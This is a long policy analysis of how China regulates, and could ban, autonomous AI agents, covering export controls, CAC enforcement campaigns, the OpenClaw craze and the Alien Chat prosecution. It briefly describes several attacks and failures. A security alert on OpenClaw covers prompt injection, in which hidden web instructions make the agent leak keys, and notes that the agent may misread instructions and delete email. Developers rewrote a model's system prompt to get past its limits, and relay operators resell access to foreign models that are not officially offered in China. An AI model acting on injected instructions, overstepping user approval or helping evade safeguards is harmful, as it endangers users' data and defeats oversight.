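China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. CSET explains that the catalogue has one part for banned technologies and a much longer part for restricted ones. In practice, exporters need a licence for anything in the restricted part. Six of the AI technologies would be banned and 17 restricted, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

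The draft followed months of discussion with industry. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reported in July that the Commerce Ministry had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign downloads of their models' weights, and that regulators wanted to keep promising start-ups from coming under Western control.

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe the entries closest to an agent ban.

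| Technology | Threshold | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Core technology of large models, such as weights, source code and architecture | 10^26 training operations, or 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten rank in certain capabilities | Licence |
| Models trained on "important data" and provided as a service | Any use, with exceptions for lawfully public data and for shares up to 0.1% that meet further conditions | Licence |
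| Models trained on "core data" and provided as a service | Any use | Ban |
| Agent technology for planning tasks, using tools, working with other agents or strategic decision-making | Set levels of task depth, accuracy, success rate and ability to operate systems | Licence |
| High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Use in those settings | Ban |
| Technology for linking and scheduling large computing clusters | More than 10,000 AI chips, plus technical criteria | Licence |

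A model needs to meet only one of the three tests in the first row. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* gives Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as examples of models with at least 2 trillion parameters. The training threshold is a tenth of Aguirre's proposed cap and a hundred times the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A domestic rule could borrow the first two tests with little change. The ranking test would be harder to use because, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), the draft export controls don't specify which rankings count. A model could also drop out of the top ten because a competitor released a better one, without becoming any safer.

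The agent thresholds are less useful because they measure how well an agent does its work, while a ban would depend on whether a person approves its actions. The thresholds could require an export licence for a highly capable agent that asks before every payment, but not for a less capable one that empties a bank account without asking.

The Straits Times quotes a Commerce Ministry spokesperson as saying that the controls should "ensure that AI remains under human control", an aim that an advocate of a ban would recognise. But the design of the draft fits a different aim, keeping the technology in China while selling its use abroad. In the ministry's view, a foreign customer imports technology by receiving a restricted model's weights and running them on a server overseas, but not by using the model through a programming interface, an app or a website. If a Chinese company runs the model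 on its own cloud abroad, that also counts as an export, but it may get a licence automatically. A developer could thus sell a fully autonomous agent worldwide from a data centre in Guizhou without a licence for the model, provided that the weights stayed there.

The export controls don't cover technology that is already public. Open-sourcing new technology counts as an export, but the ministry promises automatic licences and says, in answers reprinted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, that developers will mostly be able to export as soon as they report. Under these terms, the ministry would learn of a powerful open-weight agent shortly before its release but would rarely stop it.

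One part of the package is already binding. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreign entity take control of its owner. They report the recipient, destination, technology, use and expected value, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The requirement also covers deals that were under way on that date. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. IT之家 cites a state broadcaster's account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing.

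Companies also seem to have adjusted their products before any final rule. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their own models. The draft may not be the only reason, because American developers had been restricting their most cyber-capable models for months. Withholding the weights prevents foreigners from downloading the full Qwen model, but it doesn't restrict how Alibaba uses the model internally.

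The consultation closed on 15 November 2026. Ding and Anderson still described the controls as a proposal two days later, as did Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which was published on 3 December but apparently written while the consultation was open. The ministries have given no date for the final catalogue and may be slow to publish it. Trivium China (2026) summarises a study that describes their management of the catalogue as "weak" and the system as opaque, slow and mostly reactive. The registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

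None of this applies to the Shanghai laboratory while its model stays in China. The Commerce Ministry's power under the Foreign Trade Law begins when technology crosses the border, and a company that trains and uses an agent in one building exports nothing. To stop such a company, the State Council or the legislature would have to put the thresholds into a domestic rule, for example by making developers report any planned training run above 10^26 operations and wait for permission. Officials would then need to check the number of operations, because a company can understate it.

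Such a domestic rule would also give developers a reason to train abroad. Researchers at major Chinese laboratories are asking whether the export controls cover training or running models on foreign-owned servers overseas, according to a Reuters report cited by EconoTimes. If they don't, a company could keep its staff in Shanghai and move the forbidden training run to Malaysia.

### Investment review and the Manus deal

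China has intervened directly against one company that makes autonomous agents, but the issue was its ownership. Manus sells a general-purpose agent that can browse the web, write code and carry out long tasks. A Chinese team founded the company and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. In December 2025, Meta announced that it would buy Manus.

The state planning agency blocked the purchase in spring 2026, according to Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026), an automated news digest. Exame (2026) reports that Manus undid the deal on Beijing's orders and then announced a new funding round in October.

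The planning agency and the Commerce Ministry jointly run national security reviews of foreign investments. Foreign investors must notify them before taking control of a Chinese company in fields such as key technologies and important internet services. Officials examine the buyer, the business and the terms of the deal. They can forbid the deal, allow it with conditions, or order the parties to reverse a completed purchase.

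That last power is stronger than anything in the filing rules, and the Manus case shows that China will use it against a company that has already moved abroad. But the case is weak evidence that China is hostile to agents, because Manus kept selling its agent and raising money after officials prevented American ownership of the company.

Investment review could restrict internal use only through the conditions attached to an approval. Officials might approve a foreign stake in the Shanghai company if it promised to keep a person in charge of its research agent. But the company could avoid the condition by raising its money in China. Officials would need a new law to stop domestic research, because the existing review applies only to foreign investment.

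### Rewriting the exemption

The CAC and the six agencies that issued the 2023 Measures with it could also amend Article 2. They would face the limits on departmental rules that apply to any agent ban and would have to decide which internal systems to cover.

A training threshold would affect few organisations, because only large developers can afford 10^26 operations. The CAC already deals with most of these companies because they have public chatbots on file. Officials could ask for a declaration before a training run starts and for test accounts during it, instead of waiting for a launch that may never happen. A threshold would suit a ban aimed at superintelligence, but it would miss an agent built on a smaller model.

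A list of forbidden actions would catch smaller agents but affect far more organisations. Every wholesaler, hospital, factory and university that lets software pay its suppliers overnight would have to declare it. Provincial offices could not test all those systems one by one, so they would have to work through the companies that provide the models. These companies already count as providers when they sell access through a programming interface. They can cut off a customer, but they see only the requests that reach their models and may not be able to tell whether one of the customer's employees approved a payment.

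No supplier can cut off the laboratory, which built its own model, or a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers. To enforce a ban against these organisations, officials would have to rely on inspections, on staff willing to report their employer, or on control of the chips and electricity that large models need.

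## The enforcement record against companies

The CAC inspects AI services that face the public and punishes some of the companies behind them. It does much of this work in periodic clean-up campaigns called Qinglang ("clear and bright"), which dealt with thousands of AI products in 2025 and 2026. In the cases officials have described, companies had let their products generate forbidden content, left AI material unlabelled, mishandled personal data, or skipped a filing or security assessment. None of these cases was about a product acting without its user's approval. The usual sanction was a warning and an order to correct the problem, which would do little to deter a company that earned good money from a banned agent.

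### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The CAC launched its first campaign against AI misuse on 30 April 2025. China Daily (2025) reported that the campaign would last three months, and that its first phase would target illegal AI applications and missing labels and its second would target people who used AI for impersonation, rumours or pornography. The first phase also covered models that companies had not filed, according to Mondaq's legal review, *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*.

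The next campaign began on 30 April 2026 and ran for four months. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists seven targets for each phase. The first phase's list begins with failure to file or register a model. It also includes weak content filters, unsafe training data, data poisoning (tampering with training data to change a model's answers), missing labels, illegal uses of AI, and poor safety management of open-source models. The second phase mostly targeted content such as false news, violent videos and mangled versions of classic novels. Neither list mentions software that acts without human approval.

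| Campaign phase | AI products dealt with | Items of content removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first phase | over 3,500 | over 960,000 | about 3,700 |
| 2026, first phase | over 14,000 | over 6 million | over 26,000 |
| 2026, second phase | over 2,400 | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 |

All these figures come from the CAC. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) reports those for 2025, and the CAC gave the others in its statements of 6 July and 2 September 2026.

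In the first phase of 2026, officials dealt with four times as many products as in the first phase of 2025. They also removed nine open-source datasets and more than 1,300 listings for AI goods. Unfiled models were the CAC's first target, but it did not say how many of the 14,000 products lacked a filing. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the total how good officials are at finding unfiled models.

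The 5.61 million items reported in September must cover only the campaign's second phase, because the CAC had already reported more than 6 million in July. 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) presents the September figure as the total since the campaign began. If the two phases do not overlap, the whole campaign removed about 11.6 million items and dealt with about 16,400 products and 75,000 accounts.

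Most of the accounts probably belonged to people who posted AI material, not to companies that supply AI. The same is probably true of a separate action in February 2026. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) reports that the authorities penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, mainly because people had passed off AI material as real.

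### Shanghai's 2,700 "agents"

Officials already seem to remove AI agents in bulk through platforms. In the 2025 campaign, platforms in Shanghai had taken down about 2,700 "agents" and more than 820,000 posts by June, according to TechNode. Fifteen platforms, including the social network Xiaohongshu, the video site Bilibili and the shopping company PDD, searched their own services at the direction of the city's cyberspace office.

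Neither TechNode nor Mondaq's review describes the agents. They were most likely custom chat characters and other small bots that users build on a platform. Shanghai had only 82 models and 87 applications on file or registered at the time, so officials are unlikely to have found 2,700 separate commercial products, but users of a character app can create thousands of bots in a few weeks.

The CAC's statement of September 2026 describes agents on four platforms whose covers, profiles and generated dialogue contained pornographic or other material harmful to children. These agents were probably characters that people browse for and talk to, since software that does tasks such as paying invoices doesn't need a cover or a profile. ByteDance and Alibaba also used "agent" for the custom characters they switched off in July 2026. Shanghai's office had acted over chat characters in June 2025, when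 it summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, an app whose virtual characters had produced vulgar content.

This evidence is indirect because the September case comes from a different campaign more than a year later. There is no report that any of the 2,700 carried out tasks for their users, though a few could have, so the figure is not evidence that Shanghai can find autonomous systems.

### The CAC's totals for 2025

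The CAC also publishes totals for all its enforcement work. In 2025 its local branches summoned the operators of 5,811 websites and platforms for talks, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). That is about one fine for every 11 summonses.

Outsiders can't calculate a compliance rate from these totals, because they include only companies that officials acted against. They would need to know how many services the CAC inspected and how many passed. The same company may also appear in all three figures if officials summoned, warned and then fined it. A rise in warnings could mean that companies were behaving worse or that officials were inspecting more of them.

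The totals probably have little to do with AI either. They cover online content, data security and personal information, with no separate figure for AI services. A CAC list of ten typical cases, published on 15 September 2026, gives some idea of the mix. Only two concern generative AI, while the others include a hacked company website, a hospital with weak passwords and a property company that secretly collected customers' facial data. The CAC chose these cases as examples, so they are not a representative sample.

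Six of the eight ordinary cases on the list ended in a fine, but neither of the AI cases did. The most likely reason is that the 2023 Measures, unlike the laws on cybersecurity and personal information, set no fines of their own.

### Companies that skipped the filing or assessment

Shanghai has the most detailed record of action against companies that launched AI services without completing the required procedures. In mid-2025 its office found that several generative AI platforms had skipped their security assessments and gone on to produce pornography, violent material and content involving money laundering, and to violate people's rights over their data. Li's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that some of the companies had to make extensive corrections and suspend their services while officials reviewed them. Li does not name the companies, mention a fine or explain how officials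 found them. The legal basis was presumably the 2018 security assessment provisions together with Article 17 of the 2023 Measures.

TechNode reported at about the same time that Shanghai had penalised three services for failing to meet registration requirements. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) also mentions three Shanghai applications that operated without completing the process, probably the same ones. It adds that Zhejiang officials ordered app stores to remove a face-swapping app that had no security assessment.

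Shanghai's next announcement came on 24 November 2025. According to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*, the office went back to 26 generative AI websites that it had earlier told to remove certain functions. It opened cases against three that had refused to make corrections and penalised them, using the 2023 Measures for the first time, more than two years after they took effect. *China TMT* does not give the size of the penalties. They may be the ones from June, described differently, since both announcements involve three services.

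Five other websites got no penalty because officials had not caught them before. Some had skipped the assessment, and others offered to ghostwrite academic papers. The office told them to remove the functions in question and helped them with their filings.

So the three websites were punished mainly for refusing to fix the problem, and a company that cooperated could expect to escape punishment. This is a sensible way to bring careless companies into a filing system, but it would be much less effective for enforcing a ban. A company could sell an illegal agent until someone noticed, withdraw it when told to, and keep the earnings unless officials confiscated them.

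The CAC's September 2026 list contains a case with a clearer legal basis. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites as an "API relay", which passed users' questions to several other companies' models and returned the answers. The company had not done a security assessment, and the CAC cited the 2023 Measures and the 2018 provisions. The local office issued a warning, ordered the company to correct the breach and required that the people responsible be dealt with strictly. Officials discovered the breach during a check, but the list does not include their reason for checking this company.

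This penalty was for a missing assessment, and it is unclear from the case description whether the underlying models were on file. The three Shanghai services are the closest cases to a company being punished for offering an unfiled model, but they may have been applications that needed only the lighter registration. No company is named in any of these cases.

Inspectors apply the rules even to companies that have no model of their own. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, an article by lawyers on filing in practice, describes a company that connected its app to a filed model and assumed the model's filing covered the app. During a special inspection, the local office disagreed and required the company to complete the proper procedure. The lawyers don't identify the company or the place, or mention a penalty, but their account suggests a company couldn't escape an agent ban just by building its agent on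 someone else's approved model.

### Forbidden content

In December 2025, Chongqing's internet regulator announced penalties against the operator of an AI platform in the city's Rongchang district. The operator had not set up the legally required security and content-moderation systems. As a result, the platform's chat function generated prohibited material, and the operator failed to block it. MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) identifies the Cybersecurity Law and the 2023 Measures as the legal basis for the penalties.

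Officials ordered the operator to fix the problems by a deadline, formally warned the responsible staff, and told the company to improve its safeguards. MLex's summary doesn't mention a fine or how officials learned of the breach. They may have typed in test questions, as they do before a launch, or followed up on a complaint.

The case is a fair model for one part of an agent ban, because the regulator punished the operator for lacking controls as well as for the bad output. A similar rule could require an agent's maker to add an approval step before each payment, and officials could act if that step was missing, even if no money had yet been misdirected.

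### The first penalties for missing labels

Since 1 September 2025, companies have had to give AI-generated content an explicit label that people can see or hear, such as a line of text on a picture, and an implicit label in the file's metadata. The implicit label records the provider's name or code and a number for the item.

The first penalties came within three months, on 25 November 2025, when the CAC announced action against a batch of apps that had left out one or both labels or had failed to detect labels in material that users uploaded. It summoned the operators, set deadlines for correction, and removed some apps from app stores or took them offline. Bird & Bird's summary does not name the apps or mention any fines.

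On 28 April 2026 the CAC named ByteDance's video editor Jianying, its character-chat app Maoxiang and its image and video generator Jimeng AI. ETtoday's *AI短影音亂象叢生！「剪映」遭官方約談* (2026) reports that officials found during routine supervision that labels were missing from functions such as AI video, special effects and face-swapping. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 Measures and the labelling rules. According to etnet, the local offices summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and dealt strictly with the people responsible. The announcement did not include a fine.

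A commentary by the business outlet Yicai called this the first time regulators had publicly named and punished companies under the labelling rules, according to 聯合新聞網's *中整頓AI生成亂象 剪映、貓箱、即夢AI涉違規遭約談*. The November action was an earlier punishment, but Yicai may be right that this was the first public naming.

A smaller company on the CAC's September list fared worse. The company, based in Sichuan, ran a text-chat and image-generation mini-program, a small app that opens inside WeChat. Officials found during a check that it had added neither kind of label and had skipped the security assessment. The CAC cited the deep synthesis provisions, the labelling rules and the 2018 provisions, and ordered the mini-program offline.

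Labels are unusually easy to enforce because an inspector can generate one picture, look for the visible label and open the file to find the hidden one. The nearest equivalent in an agent ban would be a confirmation screen before each payment. An inspector could check in a minute whether that screen exists, but not whether the agent always shows it.

### Checks by app stores and platforms

The CAC relies on other companies to do much of the checking. App stores already had a legal duty to check filings. According to the CAC's July statement, Huawei added a special review of AI filings and labels to its store during the 2026 campaign. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo later tightened their standards for developers. They also rechecked apps already in their stores, in what the CAC describes as spot checks.

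Stores can do this because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) requires apps to display their filing or registration number. Suppose a developer submits a homework helper to a phone maker's store. The reviewer can ask for the number, find it on the CAC's list and check that the product and company match. If the app has no number, the store can reject it without judging the technology.

App stores could use the same procedure to keep out unapproved agents. But it would miss an approved app that became an agent through an update, because its number would still match.

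Officials also tell app stores what to remove. In the drive it reported in November 2025, Shanghai's office had local stores take down 54 apps that used generative AI in breach of the rules. These apps had got into the stores despite the stores' duty to check. These accounts include no record of a penalty for a store that let one through, and a lack of penalties may partly explain why the CAC had to press the stores again in 2026.

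Websites are harder to control because no store reviews them first. The Jiangsu company's relay ran on two ordinary websites, which someone had to find after they opened. Platforms that host other people's bots can search their own services, as the 15 in Shanghai did, but only for things they know how to recognise. Their tools are mostly built for content. According to the CAC's July account, Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and Zhipu built a system to review conversations in which a user's intentions change halfway through. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, detected and blocked people who were using AI to write viruses and phishing software. MiniMax's check comes closest to what an agent ban would need, because it is based on what the user is trying to do as well as on whether the words are acceptable.

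Complaints are the other main source of leads. The CAC opened a special reporting page for the 2026 campaign, and Jiangsu's office set up its own for five kinds of breach. Beijing combined complaints with platforms' own reviews, regular patrols and technical screening. People will readily report a chatbot that insults them or a fake video of a celebrity, but they are less likely to report an illegal agent that pays their bills correctly.

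### How quickly companies comply

Officials rarely publish how long a company took to correct a breach, but Shanghai's return visits give a rough idea of how many complied. If the three websites that refused were among the 26 it rechecked, 23 had complied, or 88 per cent. The report doesn't make clear whether they were, or how much time passed between the first order and the second visit.

The filing figures are better evidence that pressure gets companies to comply. Companies registered 35 applications in September and October 2025, according to Bird & Bird, and 224 in the same two months of 2026. Full filings rose from 73 to 133. Registrations rose fastest from July, which fits the time companies would have needed to apply after the campaign began in late April.

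Other causes probably contributed, since more companies were adding AI to their products anyway and some offices had made filing easier. Even if the campaign was the main cause, these companies had a strong reason to comply, because a registered product can stay on the market. The July 2026 closures are more like a ban, because ByteDance and Alibaba had to give something up. Both had done so by the day the new rules took effect.

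### Large and small companies

According to the announcements, the CAC treated ByteDance much as it treated the small company in Jiangsu. Each received a warning and an order to correct the breach, and in both cases the authorities dealt strictly with the people responsible. The main difference between the announcements is that the CAC named ByteDance's products but did not name the Jiangsu company.

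The outcomes look less equal in practice. Small services in Shanghai and Sichuan went offline, while the measures against ByteDance did not include suspending any of its three products. This may be because the breaches differed, not because of company size. The small companies had skipped their assessments, while ByteDance is one of the most frequent filers in the country. The published cases don't allow a fair test, because they include neither a large company that launched an unfiled model nor a small one whose only fault was a missing label.

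Accounts of how regulators dealt with the four best-known chatbots also differ in tone. 羊城派 reported in September 2026 that regulators had pressed Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot to carry out self-inspections and improve their blocking of material harmful to children. In its own statement, the CAC lists the four among platforms that had responded actively to the campaign, and praises them for stricter control of training data and output. Neither account mentions a penalty.

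In May 2025, China's National Cybersecurity Information Center publicly named 35 apps that collected more personal data than they should have, including Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan, chatbots from leading AI companies. The OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025), the source for this account, is a machine-written summary, so the details deserve some caution. It mentions no sanction beyond the naming.

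A warning has almost no consequences for a large company unless officials might follow it with a suspension. But officials would find it harder to suspend Doubao than to shut a mini-program few people have heard of. If a company kept agent functions in a leading chatbot after a ban, officials would have to decide whether to suspend it, and the record so far contains no example of such a decision.

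### Whether any sanction has concerned autonomy

Mondaq's review found that the penalties in 2025 were mainly for content safety and filing violations. The 2026 cases also include penalties for missing labels. None of these violations depended on whether the product asked for its user's approval before each step.

The nearest exception is software that runs social media accounts. In September 2026 the CAC reported action against accounts on WeChat, Weibo and Douyin that had advertised AI "hosting" tools. These tools imitate a real person, publish posts and reply to comments, presumably for hours with nobody approving each message, so they could easily count as autonomous agents.

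The CAC, however, objected to fake engagement. It listed the tools under "online water armies", the Chinese term for crowds of paid or automated commenters, and complained that they mass-produced repetitive, low-quality text. A person who approved every fake comment would have been just as guilty. The CAC also acted against the accounts that advertised the tools, but did not mention any action against the developers in its statement.

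Still, the case shows that officials can find some autonomous software when it has to work in public. The accounts it runs leave a record of posts, and a platform can look for accounts that post too much or too regularly.

### How far to trust the official totals

The campaign totals are least reliable as counts of products. The CAC combines websites, apps and agents in one figure, so a single chat character may count as much as an app with a million users. If Shanghai and the CAC counted in the same way, the city's 2,700 agents made up about 77 per cent of all the products in the first phase of 2025, and most of the "AI products" in the national total were probably chat characters. Shanghai's 820,000 posts would also make up about 85 per cent of the content. Such high shares are possible because several of China's largest content platforms are based in Shanghai, but the two offices may have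 used different methods.

The CAC's July statement also uses a vague verb, *chuzhi*, which means to deal with something and can cover anything from a warning to closure. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* translates it as "removed from cyberspace" when describing more than 14,000 products, which goes further than the Chinese text. Some of those products may have stayed online after their makers corrected a fault.

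Nobody outside the government can check the totals, because the CAC does not publish a list of the products behind them. News reports that repeat the figures do not independently confirm them, since they all draw on the same announcements. Local offices also have a reason to report large numbers during a national campaign, although there is no direct evidence that they inflated these totals.

The individual cases are more credible than the totals because each includes a stated breach, a sanction and usually a cited law. Users of ByteDance's Jianying could also check whether the labels appeared. Most of the smaller cases can't be checked this way because the CAC withholds the company's name. The totals are reasonable evidence that officials and platforms can remove AI products and content in large numbers, but they don't show how many unfiled services are still running.

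## Individual developers and open-source agents

Officials and platforms could find the companies they punished because those companies offered something to the public. A person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it as an agent at home has nothing to file, because they aren't offering it to anyone. The closest test of how China treats such people came in early 2026, when OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into an agent, spread quickly among private users. Government bodies warned about its security and kept it off some official and bank computers, but no report describes officials stopping a private person from running it at home.

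### When a private person has to file

The 2023 Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide a service to the public in mainland China. Article 22 includes individuals among possible providers, so developers who work alone are not exempt. Home users do not have to file because they provide no service.

If a programmer in China runs an open-weight model on her home computer and lets it sort her files and answer her email, her legal position depends on what else she does with it.

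| What she does | Does she have to file? |
|---|---|
| Runs the agent for herself | No |
| Lets her family use it | Almost certainly not |
| Installs it on customers' laptops for a fee | Unclear, but probably not if they run it themselves |
| Publishes the code or an altered copy of the model | Unclear, because a file is not obviously a service |
| Opens it to strangers through a website or chat group | Yes, if it meets the public-opinion test, which the CAC reads broadly |

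It makes no difference whether a developer charges strangers for access. The number of users might matter, but the Measures set no minimum, so she can't tell whether a chat group with 200 members still counts as private.

A developer who opens her agent to strangers will probably need the full generative AI filing if she runs the model herself. The review takes months, and she would presumably have to set up a company first, because the forms ask for a business licence. Few hobbyists will do this, and some will share their agents quietly instead.

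Her computer also limits which models she can run. Kimi K3 has at least 2 trillion parameters, which fill about a terabyte of memory when stored at four bits each, roughly 30 times what a well-equipped home computer has. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming machine, but it is much less capable. Anyone who wants a home agent to use a leading model has to rent access to the model, usually from a company that can cut them off.

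### How OpenClaw spread

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025. Gordon (2026) explains in *‘Raise a lobster’* that the user chooses a model from an AI company, and OpenClaw, which is not itself a model, supplies instructions for splitting a goal into smaller tasks, connections to other software, and a memory of what the agent has done. It runs on the user's own machine and can check email, answer some messages and make reservations. If it sends those answers without asking the user, it is the kind of system an agent ban would cover.

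On a Friday in March 2026, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have the company's engineers install OpenClaw on their laptops. Students, retirees and office workers joined the craze, which people called "raising a lobster" after the program's logo. Freelance engineers charged 500 yuan (about US$72) to install the program in a customer's home, and also charged nervous customers to remove it.

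Large companies made OpenClaw easier to get. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu supported it or a version of it through their cloud services, and AI developers released their own products, such as MaxClaw and Kimi Claw.

Local governments offered subsidies for OpenClaw projects. Hefei's high-tech zone provided up to 10 million yuan in computing vouchers, according to *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026), which also lists Changshu among the supporters. Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for uses in robotics and industry. Reports of the maximum in Shenzhen's Longgang district range from 2 million to 10 million yuan, apparently because they describe different parts of its support plans.

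### Warnings and restrictions

On 10 March the national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, warned in an alert that OpenClaw's default settings were weak and that an attacker who got in could take control of the whole computer. Hidden instructions in a web page could make the agent reveal the user's keys. The agent could also misinterpret the user's instructions and delete important email, and some of its plugins were malicious.

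CNCERT is under the CAC, according to Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026). So part of the organisation that runs the filing system knew about OpenClaw, but treated it as a security problem rather than an undeclared AI service.

The industry ministry's vulnerability database published advice for OpenClaw users. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that users were told to install only the latest official version, give the agent as few permissions as possible and limit its exposure to the internet. They were also told not to use third-party copies, run the agent from an administrator account or turn off its activity logs. This advice assumes that people will keep using the program.

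The Indian Express' *China warns state agencies, banks against installing apps running OpenClaw* cites a Bloomberg report that government agencies, state companies and some of the largest banks had received notices against installing it on office devices. Many had to report existing installations so that superiors could check and possibly remove them. Some employees also could not use it on personal phones connected to company networks, and the ban reportedly extended to relatives of military personnel. But some notices only required prior approval and did not ban OpenClaw outright.

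The restriction on military families is the closest officials came to limiting private use. It presumably depended on the armed forces' authority over their own personnel, and the CAC has no similar authority over other households.

One of China's national vulnerability databases recorded 111 flaws in OpenClaw between 14 and 28 April, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. That is more than seven a day, but the figure doesn't measure attacks, and popular open-source software attracts many people who look for flaws. OpenClaw also has add-ons called "skill" packages that teach the agent a task, and another government centre found a large number of fake ones containing Trojan viruses.

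On 8 May the central government nonetheless issued the 2026 Agent Opinions, which promote agents. Xinhua illustrated its report on them with a photograph of a phone running OpenClaw. Companies also kept using OpenClaw. Tuya Smart, a cloud platform company, said it had given its whole workforce "digital employees" based on a modified version.

By September the OpenClaw craze in China had faded, and more copies of the software were running in the United States. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) attributes the decline largely to the difficulty of using the software and the cost of tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for a model's work.

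The episode is weak evidence about how well China could enforce a ban, because officials never tried to stop private use. But it does show that a ban might arrive only after an agent is in wide use. OpenClaw went from its first release to mass installation in about four months, roughly as long as the CAC took to bring the 2023 Measures from draft into force. The episode also suggests that cost and inconvenience alone would discourage many casual users, without officials having to track them down.

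### The Alien Chat case

Courts have sent two people to prison over a small AI product because of what it generated. The product, Alien Chat, was a companion app whose users talked to virtual characters. 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) summarises the first court's findings. From May 2023 the defendants and others developed the app and connected it to a foreign language model. To get past the model's moral limits, they rewrote its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. They promoted the app by ranking popular characters and rewarding the people who wrote them.

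In April 2024 a user reported the app. Police arrested the two defendants and the service closed. It had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (about US$500,000). Police experts examined 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users and classified 3,618 (29 per cent) as obscene. The obscene chats involved 141 of the 150 users. The sample covered only paying users, so the share across all users may differ.

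In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai convicted both defendants of making obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years and the other to 18 months. They appealed, and the appeal court adjourned its first hearing in January 2026 pending expert opinions on the technology, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). On 3 December 2026 the appeal court changed the offence to making *and disseminating* obscene material but kept the sentences.

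The lawyers disagreed about who had made the chats. The defence said that the developers had edited the prompt to make the characters livelier, and that the chats were private conversations that users had helped create, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判，開發者及營運者一審判囚4年及1年6個月* (2026). The first court accepted that private chats do not circulate in the usual way, but found that the developers had designed the app to keep producing obscene content and had real control over its output. It is unclear why the appeal court added dissemination.

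This reasoning could apply to an agent. If a developer's instructions told a purchasing agent never to ask for approval, a court could hold the developer responsible for the purchases, even though the model chose each one. The developer would be harder to blame if the agent asked for approval by default and a customer turned that setting off.

Officials considered several offences before the trial. 新京报's *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (2026) reports that police opened the case as "illegal use of information networks", which covers setting up websites for certain illegal activities. This offence came closest to punishing the operation of the service itself, but prosecutors did not include it in the final charge.

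The app had also skipped its security assessment and filing, according to court papers described in Sud.ua's *В Китае впервые рассматривается уголовное дело в отношении ИИ-сервиса*, but the defendants did not go to prison for that. The app's chats would have broken the same criminal law even if it had completed both steps. An unfiled app with harmless output would more likely have been ordered to correct the breach, like the companies in the CAC's published cases.

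*Six Developers Sentenced in China for AI Jailbreaking to Monetize Obscene Content*, a report on an anonymous website, describes a possible second case, in which six developers were convicted in Yuyao, Zhejiang, after earning about US$24,000 through illegal payment channels and cryptocurrency. The source is too weak to support any conclusion about how often such cases occur.

### Tutorials, tools and resold access

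Officials have also acted against people who help others use unapproved AI. The 2025 Qinglang campaign targeted tutorials and tools for unauthorised generative AI, according to *China — Qinglang 2024 Special Campaign (Combating the Abuse of AI Technology)*, a database page based on a note by the Han Kun lawyer Zhichao Duan. The page dates the campaign to November 2024, but its details match the one that began in April 2025. The CAC's notice gave face-swapping tools and voice synthesisers as examples. TechNode reported that officials in Shanghai penalised more than 1,400 accounts during the campaign, though it is unclear how many had offered tutorials.

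Under a ban, regulators could use the same approach against guides to building agents. Video platforms can easily find a popular lesson called "install your own lobster". They would have more trouble with ordinary programming lessons, which teach most of what a person needs to build an agent.

The resale of access to foreign models is a better test, because police have acted against some sellers. Anthropic and OpenAI do not officially serve mainland China, so small businesses sell access to their models through relays like the one that officials penalised in Jiangsu. 中国新闻周刊's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026) explains how the illegal relays work. The operator registers or buys many accounts with a foreign AI company, pools them behind a server outside China, and sells access well below the official price. Starting a relay costs 2,000 to 5,000 yuan, and free software handles the billing.

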